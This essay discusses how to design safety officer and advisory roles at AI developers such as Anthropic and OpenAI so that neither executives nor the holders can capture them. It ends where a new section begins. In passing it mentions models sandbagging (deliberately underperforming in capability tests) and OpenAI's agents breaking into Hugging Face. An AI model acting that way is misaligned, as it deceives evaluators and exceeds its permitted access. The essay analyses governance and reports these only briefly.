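# How to design safety roles at AI developers that neither managers nor their holders can capture

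## Safety roles at AI developers and two ways they can be captured

A safety role is a post at or around an AI developer with a duty to judge, test or stop the developer's systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both have such posts. The holder is the person who occupies the post at a given time. For example, Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish in 2024 as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who carries out its safety policy, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

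A safety role at an AI developer can be captured by managers or by its holder. Executives may weaken the role until its holder approves whatever they want to release. The holder may come to treat the role's powers as personal property to keep, trade or pass to a friend. These roles are hard to design mostly because a rule against one kind of capture often makes the other easier.

### The company around the role

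The chief executive runs a company from day to day, hires its senior staff and can usually dismiss them. The board, a small group of directors with legal authority over the company, appoints and can remove the chief executive. This power of removal can be weaker in practice than in law. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he returned within days and the board was replaced.

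Directors of an ordinary company look after its shareholders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its founding documents. This form gives directors legal room to hold back a profitable product, but it doesn't create a safety role or protect anyone who holds one.

Outsiders know about safety roles largely from safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. Developers can rewrite these documents, so a role that exists only in one of them can change within weeks. Anthropic put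 five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and its model Astra had come close to the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack capability.

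### Who decides what on an ordinary release

When a developer wants to sell access to a new model, an evaluator tests it and decides what the results mean. OpenAI, for example, tests for certain dangerous capabilities during development and again before deployment, and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Deciding whether a model meets that threshold requires judgement. The evaluator chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model to show its capabilities, and has to interpret mixed results. Models may also do worse in a test than they would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by either finding a test method that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

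Evaluators may work for the developer or for someone else. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026.

The safety officer reviews the evaluators' results and the safeguards (such as filters that block dangerous requests, or limits on who may use the model) and judges whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Companies differ in how binding that judgement is. Anthropic's RSO makes the final determination jointly with the chief executive. At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does this task and can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership then decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

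An incident responder has the authority to decide, after an alert, whether to stop or restrict a model that is already running. On most releases, the responder decides that an alarm does not justify a halt and stops nothing. The tools for raising alerts and halting models have become fast. OpenAI designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. For models on the company's research systems, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a tool that halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

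People in these roles also have work to do at stages other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, a safety officer would approve a model's training as well as its release.

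### What a safety role consists of

The same few parts make up all of these roles, whatever the title on the door.

- The mandate is the written statement of what the role must do, may do and may not do. Anthropic's policy lists six duties for the RSO, which range from approving development and deployment decisions to reviewing major contracts.
- Appointment covers who chooses the holder and whether anyone else has to agree. A board that must ratify a choice has more say than a board that the chief executive merely consults.
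- Term and removal cover how long the holder serves, whether the term can be renewed, who may dismiss the holder and for what reasons. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. Caputo offers the arrangement as a model for AI developers.
- The reporting line determines whom the holder answers to, and who reviews the holder's work and sets the holder's pay.
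- Pay and budget include shares in the company, which may gain value from the very release that the holder is judging. Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from having any financial interest in the company. The governance section of the same policy has no such rule for the RSO.
- Access to information is what the holder can see without asking a favour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Without some such process, an officer or responder learns of a problem only if a colleague chooses to mention it.

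Public documents tend to describe the duties of safety roles more fully than their terms or protections from dismissal. Anthropic's governance section details what the Responsible Scaling Officer does but sets no term for the post and no limit on dismissal. Caputo likewise found no protection from removal for the Safety Advisory Group in OpenAI's first framework.

### Capture by management

Capture by management means that the role comes to serve the executives it is meant to check. The idea comes from the study of government. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Readers now identify his article with the phrase "regulatory capture", though he never used it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

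This kind of capture is easier inside a company, because a chief executive can simply appoint a friendly safety officer, while an industry has to lobby for a friendly regulator. The chief executive can also cut the officer's budget, narrow the mandate or delay awkward results. Caputo described a version of this risk at OpenAI under its first framework. The chief executive controlled who sat on the groups that oversaw model safety, and the board depended on those groups for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

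A safety role has been captured when its holder changes a recommendation to suit the people who will receive it. Openly overruling a recommendation is not capture. OpenAI's leadership has the right to reject what the SAG recommends, and when it does, the board can find the disagreement. Capture leaves no such disagreement to find, so it is hard to prove from outside. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that puts growth and speed above safety. Such a culture would make capture by management easier, but the allegation concerns the company as a whole and does not establish that any particular officer or evaluator gave in to management.

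### Capture by the holder

Capture by the holder means that the holder uses the role's powers, information or standing for personal benefit, with or without a bribe. A veto over a product that the whole company is waiting for is valuable to the holder, and few colleagues can tell whether the holder used it well, because the evidence is technical and much of it is secret. Stigler's article applies here too, since he expected every occupation with enough political power to try to control who may enter it.

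Strictness alone doesn't show that a safety officer has captured the role. An officer who blocks three releases in a row on good evidence is doing the job, even if sales suffer.

### An invented case

At an imaginary developer, the safety officer can veto any release, but the chief executive appointed the officer and can dismiss them at will. Evaluators report that a new model gives real help with cyberattacks and that testers got past its safeguards in an afternoon. The chief executive mentions that the officer's post is up for review in the spring, and the officer approves the release.

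This is capture by management, because the approval served the executives whom the officer was there to check, and they got it through the officer's fear of dismissal. The officer also benefited by keeping the job, but that does not make it private gain.

Some months later another model is ready and its test results are clean. The officer lets the head of product know that approval will come sooner once twelve engineers move to the safety team. They move, and the model is released. This time the holder has captured the role, by using a power meant for dangerous models to gain staff when nobody thought the model was dangerous. A bigger safety team may be good for safety, and a mandate can include the right to ask for one. Anthropic's RSO, for example, has a duty to oversee whether the policy gets sufficient resources. An officer who asks the board for twelve engineers and gives reasons stays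 within such a mandate. But once an officer has traded approval for staff, that approval is no longer good evidence about the model.

The officer later decides to leave and persuades the chief executive to appoint an old friend, whom nobody else interviews. The holder has again captured the role, this time by treating it as theirs to pass on. If the chief executive agreed because the friend never says no to anyone, management has captured it too.

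Finally, the officer joins a rival developer and brings knowledge gained in the post, including the weak points of the safeguards and the abilities of unreleased models. This too is capture by the holder. But skill at judging risk belongs to the person who acquired it, and a former officer who warns the public about a danger is not exploiting the post for private gain. Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause (an undertaking not to criticise the company) will prevent staff from raising safety concerns. A rule that treated everything a departing officer knows as company property would let management silence the officer.

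### Why protection cuts both ways

Suppose the same officer had a five-year term, and the chief executive could dismiss the officer only for serious misconduct and only with the board's consent. The remark about a review in the spring would no longer put pressure on the officer, so the unsafe approval would become less likely. But a rule that protects the officer from the chief executive can also protect the officer from everyone else, and the trade for engineers would become safer for the officer. The trade leaves no document and may not count as misconduct under any written rule. The chief executive is best placed to notice it, but a complaint from the chief executive will look like retaliation.

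Shorter terms have the opposite drawback, because a member who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to please whoever makes the appointments. Under OpenAI's first framework, membership of the SAG rotated yearly, which gave members little time to entrench themselves. Caputo objects that it also left little room for institutional memory.

Some rules at least partly avoid the trade-off. When an Anthropic employee reports a possible breach of the policy and the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The RSO then answers to someone other than the chief executive. But the rule applies only when someone files a report, and employees might never have reported the trade in the invented case.

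Writing on AI governance deals mostly with capture by management. Caputo's article, for example, proposes protection from removal, board ratification of appointments and a fund that does not depend on the company's growth, all as defences against the chief executive. It lists friction, slower decisions and money spent on safety that could have gone elsewhere as drawbacks of independence, but does not discuss the officer who abuses the protection.

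There are five main views on how to build a safety role that resists both kinds of capture. One would place a safety officer in senior management, close enough to decisions to affect them. Another would protect that officer from the chief executive, chiefly through rules on removal, pay and reporting. A third would limit what the holder can do with the office, including how long they keep it and where they work next. A fourth would split the work among several functions so that no single post is worth capturing. A fifth would have evaluators and auditors outside the company do much of the judging. A developer can combine these, though some of them conflict. For example, an officer who sits in senior management is hard to shield from the chief executive who leads it.

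## The case for a safety officer in senior management

A safety officer in senior management works beside the executives who plan models, assign staff and choose release dates, and so can change a model while changes are still easy to make. The drawback is that the officer depends on the people the role exists to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted this drawback, in different forms, and have explained some of the benefits they expect.

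### The advantages of being close

In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, moved the company's safety teams under an executive responsible for both research and safety. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

An early role matters because many of the choices that make a model dangerous come before anyone tests the finished product. Suppose a developer plans a training run that will probably make a model much better at breaking into computers. An officer at the planning meeting can ask for isolated machines and working monitors before the run begins, but one who first sees the model a week before launch can only accept or refuse something the company has already spent months on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*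 also requires decisions that can't wait for a launch meeting. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place during development, not just by release. If it hasn't yet specified what safeguards would be sufficient at that level, it must halt further development.

The officer also needs to understand the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy changes that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A lawyer could check that the tests had taken place, but could hardly judge whether the model had crossed the threshold.

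Some faults are visible only to people with technical training. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These included best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. A test without these techniques can make a model look weaker than it is, and the report of that test will still look complete.

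A safety officer also needs standing with other teams, because safety work takes engineers and computing time from them and sometimes delays their launches. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its safety goals need collaboration, and "in some cases sacrifices", from several parts of the company, and that they can conflict with commercial priorities. An executive can ask a fellow executive for such a sacrifice directly, whereas a junior officer has to send the request upwards and hope that somebody with more authority takes it up. Sam Altman seems to have had this in mind when he announced a new head of preparedness in February 2026 and said he looked forward to working with him "to make the changes we will need across our entire company", as Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reported.

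Speed has become a stronger argument for a safety officer in senior management as releases have come closer together. In a memo to staff, Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and faced bigger coordination problems around safety than ever. An officer who already knows the model and the people can settle some questions in an afternoon, while Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days.

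Finally, a senior officer can share in the decision itself. An executive can thank an adviser for a warning and carry on, but if the officer's approval is required, the chief executive has to persuade the officer or openly change the rule. Making the officer share responsibility for the company's results may also reduce capture by the holder. A gatekeeper who is blamed for disasters but not for delays has a reason to refuse too often. An officer who also answers for results has a reason to avoid needless refusals. However, that officer also has a reason to avoid justified refusals that would hurt results, which gives management a way to capture the role.

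These advantages support giving the officer information, expertise and a vote. They are a much weaker reason to let the chief executive choose the officer or set the officer's pay, because the officer could attend the same meetings while employed by another organization or reporting to someone else. Even so, the companies have mostly adopted all of these arrangements.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

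Anthropic comes closest to the full design. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect from 8 July 2026, commits the company to keep the post of RSO and gives the holder six duties:

- to propose updates to the policy as needed;
- to approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
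- to oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources;
- to receive and address reports of possible breaches;
- to make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The list is open-ended, since the duties "include (but are not limited to)" these six. The policy also gives the officer at least one other power. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a public risk report covers a sufficiently capable model and the RSO finds that the company has cut so much from the report that outsiders can't assess it. The chief executive and the board can make the same finding, so a review could still be required if the officer refused to make it.

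The most important shared power concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Company specialists write the draft and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees select some of the directors. But the board and the LTBT must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on what its competitors are doing.

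The natural reading of the procedure is that both the safety officer and the chief executive must sign a Risk Report, so the officer can block a report by refusing to sign. But the procedure has no rule for a disagreement between the two. An officer who refuses therefore depends on the chief executive to accept that reading when the chief executive would prefer another.

The timing is a second weak point. Because Risk Reports follow a calendar, a new model will often come out between two of them. (Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.) For releases between reports, the RSO's authority comes from the duty to approve "relevant" decisions about development and deployment. Anthropic doesn't define "relevant" there, and the RSO decides what unclear words in the policy mean. Depending on how bold they are, an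 RSO could read the word to cover every release or almost none without breaking a rule.

### One person with several powers

The RSO and the chief executive together propose changes to the rules. The RSO also interprets the existing rules, approves decisions under them, and receives complaints about breaches, although staff can choose to complain to somebody else. Combining these powers in one role has practical benefits. The person who applies a rule every week is usually the first to see that it works badly, and staff know whom to ask. If four people held the four powers, each could assume that another was handling a problem.

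The danger is that an officer under pressure can change or reinterpret a rule instead of breaking it. Anthropic's review of the first year of its policy gives a small example. The company finished its latest round of tests three days past its own three-month limit. It explained that the extra days had allowed better testing, judged that the lapse posed minimal risk, and extended the limit to six months in the next version to avoid rushed work.

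This may well have been right, since three days is a short delay and hurried tests can miss dangerous abilities. But Anthropic missed a deadline, judged the miss harmless and then doubled the time allowed. Under the present policy the RSO would take part in each of those steps, and the public could not tell whether the correction was sensible or merely convenient. The same problem arises with the thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. The chief executive and the RSO propose such revisions, which the board must approve, and the same two people then judge the risk of the models the thresholds apply to.

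The combination would also help an officer who wanted to profit from the post. They could offer a product team a favourable interpretation of the policy, which leaves less of a trace than a waiver. The officer in the invented case, who traded an approval for twelve engineers, could have made a similar trade by declaring that a contract fell outside the policy.

The policy's governance section sets no fixed term for the RSO, no limit on dismissal and no procedure for appointment. None of the changes that Anthropic logged between October 2024 and May 2026 added such a procedure. The policy also doesn't require the RSO to be senior, though the case for this design depends on seniority. It defines the RSO as "a designated member of staff", which could describe almost any employee. A few details do imply high rank. The joint sign-off appears under the heading "Executive approval", and staff who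 want to report a breach must be able to go to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. That requirement makes sense only if some executives might report to the RSO.

In practice, the holders have been very senior. In October 2024, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from McCandlish, its chief technology officer. Both were co-founders. McCandlish had held the post for about a year and remained chief technology officer. Anthropic announced the change together with the second version of its policy and said it was also recruiting a head of responsible scaling to help with the growing work. The post and its powers carried over, and Anthropic presented the change as a routine handover.

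A chief executive would find it hard to intimidate a co-founder. If Kaplan were removed from the post, he would lose only one of several titles, and colleagues would notice if he objected to a release and was overruled. But that independence comes from who he is. A later chief executive could give the same post, with the same six duties, to a newly hired manager who would be much less able to carry them out. A founder is also likely to own a good deal of the company, which gives him a personal interest in its growth. And an officer with a second executive job has to judge, as RSO, some of what he helped to build in that job.

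### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI also relies on senior staff to judge safety, but they can only advise on the final decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives two reports about a model. The Capabilities Report contains the test results, which the group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. The Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could still happen, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The SAG then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

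The group has authority over a few earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it has the final say when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. These powers matter because nobody recommends safeguards for a model that falls outside the framework.

OpenAI Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions needed within the group. The leadership then makes "all final decisions", including accepting any remaining risk and choosing whether to release. It can also act without the group's participation, and under the framework the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse a decision where necessary.

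The rule against filibustering helps prevent capture by the holder, whether or not OpenAI intended it to. A member who can't delay a release can't use the threat of delay to bargain for staff or favours. But the rule also lets the chief executive release a model while a group of worried experts is still asking for another week of tests. The framework also tells the group to make its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk. Members who hope for another term will probably read this as pressure to ask for less.

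Anthropic's RSO and OpenAI's SAG therefore fail in nearly opposite ways. The RSO has enough power to be worth capturing and few written limits on using it. The SAG has too little power to attract people who want to profit from it, but the chief executive selects its members every year and can ignore their advice. One modest safeguard is that OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendations, within limits for very sensitive information, which gives them some chance of finding out if the leadership overruled the group.

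In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework also refers readers to the appendix of the older one for the governance of deployment, so the chief executive's authority over release did not change.

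OpenAI's newer framework lets more people propose changes to it than the earlier version did. The SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership may all do so, and the legal department runs the process. At Anthropic, only the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy. OpenAI's arrangement makes it harder for one officeholder to bend the rules privately. But it also puts lawyers in charge of the process, and because their job is to determine what the law requires, they may be less helpful to an officer who wants to go beyond it.

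OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* by August. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when the company announced the rewrite, it had already determined that Astra might have reached that level. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios. Senior people with full access to the research evidently foresaw the threshold, since they had written about it, but they still did not finish the new rules in time.

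OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, and suspended many research projects involving Astra or cyberattacks until they met a tougher security standard. In November it wrote that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These pauses are good evidence that executives can stop profitable work. But they all came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, though OpenAI said in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The pauses don't show how the same executives would treat an officer's warning if no public embarrassment had come before it.

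OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. In the November post, the company wrote that the determinations from these reviews "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under the April 2025 framework, the SAG was responsible for reviewing the reports on every deployment that the framework covered. The softer wording could be loose drafting, particularly as the sentence also refers to earlier stages that the old rules covered only in some cases. If it describes the practice accurately, OpenAI no longer always has to consult the SAG, which already had only an advisory role.

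### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have been less inclined to give one person the job. Google DeepMind described its arrangements in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta in its *Frontier AI Framework* of the same month, and xAI in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. The table compares these with the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

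| Developer | Who judges a model's risk | One senior officer with a share in the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The RSO and the chief executive, on a report by in-house specialists | Yes |
| OpenAI | The SAG, which advises the chief executive or a designated person | No |
| Google DeepMind | Company governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | No, councils decide |
| Meta | Researchers inside and outside the company, subject to review by senior decision-makers | No, the decision-makers are an unnamed group |
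| xAI | "Risk owners", whom the company planned to appoint for separate risks | No, several people share the work |

A council is harder than a single post for one person to exploit, and a chief executive has to win over more people to capture it. But outsiders can't easily find out who on a council agreed to what, and they can't see whether its members stay. OpenAI announced its heads of preparedness by name, and reporters have followed what became of them, so its turnover is unusually visible, though it may be no worse than at other developers.

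### What happened to OpenAI's senior safety posts

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a test of how much a safety team gains from having senior leaders. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, who was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike complained publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the amount it promised.

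OpenAI replied that it was spreading the work across its other research teams, and Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. So the research continued in some form. But OpenAI had promised the computing power to a team, and when the team closed, nobody was left to claim it. Hardly anyone at OpenAI had a higher standing than Sutskever, which suggests that a senior title doesn't secure resources. He isn't a clean example, though, because he had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November and his influence had shrunk since then.

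OpenAI's head of preparedness changed more quietly. The company announced the Preparedness team in 2023, under Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor Aleksander Madry, to assess catastrophic risks from its models. In July 2024 it moved Madry to work on AI reasoning and said he would still contribute to safety. Other researchers left the team soon afterwards, according to Mint. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Madry, but by the middle of 2025 he had become OpenAI's head of recruiting.

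The post then stood empty for more than half a year. The SAG kept its duties under the framework, and Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, still led the wider safety organisation, but OpenAI lacked a senior person whose whole job was to prepare for catastrophic risks. The company evidently thought this worth correcting. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that it advertised the post in December 2025 at a base salary of up to $555,000 a year and had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic by February.

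Scandinaro had the technical background that this design calls for. He had spent nine months on Anthropic's technical staff and had previously worked at Google DeepMind on synthetic data for its Gemini models. Altman, the chief executive, publicly called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere" and promised to work with him very closely. This support gave Scandinaro standing from the first day, but it also made that standing depend on Altman. The offer also included shares in the company, which created a conflict of interest.

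Five months later OpenAI reorganised. Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving. The safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Reports differed on whether Heidecke's post still existed. PYMNTS, citing Wired, reported that it continued under Jain. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety was replacing the role.

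Mark Chen presented the change as a way of bringing safety closer to decisions. In one sense it did, because Glaese can influence a model's training from the start, as few separate safety officers could. But she also has research to deliver. If a training run is late and a safety test is inconclusive, she is responsible for both problems. She can then settle privately a conflict that two executives might once have taken to the chief executive, and nobody else would learn of it.

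The Preparedness team changed next, and people still dispute how much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and divided its work among existing teams. The company described this as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI then denied disbanding the team and said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

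Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. Constantin concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". That may be slightly overstated, because Jain presumably sees all of it. But she also runs the rest of safety systems, and Mark Chen's memo in July had placed her under Glaese. In February the chief executive had promised to work very closely with the head of preparedness. By August the people responsible for each catastrophic risk reported to Jain, and OpenAI's quoted reply did not mention a head of preparedness. The assessments continued, but the people responsible for them now seem to be further from the top of the company.

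David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned in October and argued in The Atlantic that AI developers should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His job gave him some knowledge of what OpenAI tells the public about safety, so his judgement deserves attention. But his resignation is one person's verdict on the company and doesn't establish that managers had distorted any particular decision.

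The other changes don't prove capture by management either. Rival developers pay well for these skills, and OpenAI loses other executives too. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, gave up her post for medical reasons the same month Heidecke left. Frequent changes even make capture by the holder a little less likely. But the case for a senior officer rests on knowledge of the company and influence with colleagues, which both take time to build. A new officer has the title and is invited to the meeting, but still has to learn which engineer to call about an odd test result.

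OpenAI's record also shows a difficulty with keeping this design and protecting the officer from dismissal, because a company can change who does the safety work without dismissing anyone. Madry and Quiñonero Candela both changed jobs inside the company, and the Preparedness team's work moved to other managers without any reported dismissals. A chief executive who wants a less troublesome safety officer can offer the current one an interesting new job, or leave the officer in place and move the staff.

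## The case for protecting the officer from the chief executive

People who favour protecting the safety officer want the board to take over some of the chief executive's power to appoint the officer, set their pay and remove them. The officer could still work beside the engineers, but the chief executive would no longer control the career of someone who had refused to approve a release.

### An independent agency inside the company

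In 2024 Caputo proposed that AI developers copy the American government's independent agencies, such as the Federal Reserve, which carry out public duties but are partly shielded from the president's control. He explains that a president who controlled the Federal Reserve might overstimulate the economy before each election, because the good headlines would come before the damage. A chief executive who controls a safety team must similarly choose between launching a product this quarter and delaying it to prevent a harm that may never come.

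The proposal requires a board or trust strong enough to override the chief executive, and safety teams that answer to that body instead of to management. Caputo doesn't expect either to work alone. He cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that an internal team won't last unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. A strong board also needs someone inside the company to tell it what is going on. By Caputo's account, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the company replaced its original board.

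He then suggests four changes, using OpenAI's Preparedness team and SAG as his example. One is for the board to ratify appointments, not just advise on them. Ratification would stop a plainly unsuitable candidate but would be less effective against a pleasant, competent one who never says no, since directors who see one name at a time have little to compare it with. A board that wanted more influence could ask for a shortlist or run the search itself.

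Caputo also wants removal protection, a rule that limits who may dismiss the officer and for what reasons. He models it on the Federal Reserve's for-cause rule, but he doesn't list the causes that would apply to a safety team or say who would judge them. OpenAI replaced two heads of preparedness by transferring them, so a useful rule would also have to cover transfers, pay cuts, and the loss of staff or access.

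The model for funding is again the Federal Reserve, which is funded by interest on government securities and so doesn't depend on Congress for a yearly budget. Caputo would pay for the safety teams from a fund independent of the company's growth, so that their members could stand up to the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods. But safety teams also need time on the company's own chips to test a frontier model. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get that time, and a fund wouldn't give a team priority. Anyone in a safety role who draws a salary from the fund but owns shares in the company would also still gain from a release.

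The last change is a direct reporting line to the board. Under OpenAI's first framework, the Preparedness team reported its findings to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decided whether to send a case on to the leadership and the board. If the team saw a danger and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing, and the directors might never learn of the team's concern. A direct line would let the team tell them itself. Directors would also receive more raw technical material, which they would need time and some expertise to use.

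Caputo concedes that his proposal would add delay and expense. He also concedes that American law has been moving against independent agencies since at least *Seila Law v. CFPB*, the 2020 Supreme Court decision that ended removal protection for the head of a consumer finance agency. Much of the concern in that case was that letting subordinates resist would weaken "energy in the executive."

Caputo replies that regulation requires accepting some friction, and that a company differs from a government. The president and the agencies are all supposed to serve the public, so arguments about agency independence are about how to divide power for a shared purpose. An AI developer has no such shared purpose, because one part of the company earns money and another is there to protect the public. Caputo thinks the public benefits if the part that protects it has some protection from the part that earns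 money.

This is a fair answer to the legal objection, but a weaker one to the complaint about delay. The public also loses if an officer holds back a useful and harmless model for six months. The reply also depends on a protected officer continuing to serve the public, but protection mainly removes one reason not to. Caputo himself thinks outside regulation would still be necessary, and that the failure of OpenAI's first board shows how institutions can give way under pressure.

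### How staggered terms slow a takeover

A chief executive who can't dismiss the members of a safety group can still wait for their terms to end and then replace them. Staggered terms, which end at different times, make the wait longer.

If a group's five members serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year, a new chief executive who controls all the appointments can fill only one seat a year and needs three years to appoint a majority. If all five serve one-year terms, the chief executive can replace the whole group at a single renewal. OpenAI's SAG also has one-year terms and is no harder to replace.

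The same arithmetic works for other groups. If a group has *n* seats and evenly spaced terms of *T* years, *n*/*T* seats fall vacant each year. When *n* is odd, a majority is (*n* + 1)/2 seats, so appointing one takes about *T*(*n* + 1)/(2*n*) years. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats and 14-year terms, so appointing a majority takes eight years, or two full presidential terms. For a commission with five seats and seven-year terms, it takes a little over four years. The time needed is always slightly more than half a term, so longer terms add far more delay than extra seats do.

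An early resignation can break the schedule. If the successor receives a full new term, two seats may later fall vacant in the same year. Appointing the successor only for the remainder of the old term avoids this. A chief executive who can change the size of the group could also get around the schedule by enlarging the group from five members to eleven and filling the six new seats, which would give an immediate majority. The board therefore has to fix the number of members. In a group like the SAG, whose chair has the final say within the group, the choice of chair can matter more than the majority.

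Control of a group with staggered terms can change quickly, as it did in 2025 at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law. The commission had five seats with seven-year terms. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), two Republicans and three Democrats led it when President Trump took office in January. He named a new chair on his first day, as the law allowed. The former chair, a Democrat, resigned within weeks, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March, Trump dismissed the other two Democrats before their terms expired, leaving only Republicans.

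Staggering terms adds little unless there are also limits on dismissal. It can't help a lone safety officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because there are no other terms to stagger. A fixed term would still help that officer a little, since a dispute over one release usually lasts weeks and a term lasts years. But long terms can also entrench the officer, which worries people who want to limit what the holder can do with the office.

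### Compliance officers in investment funds

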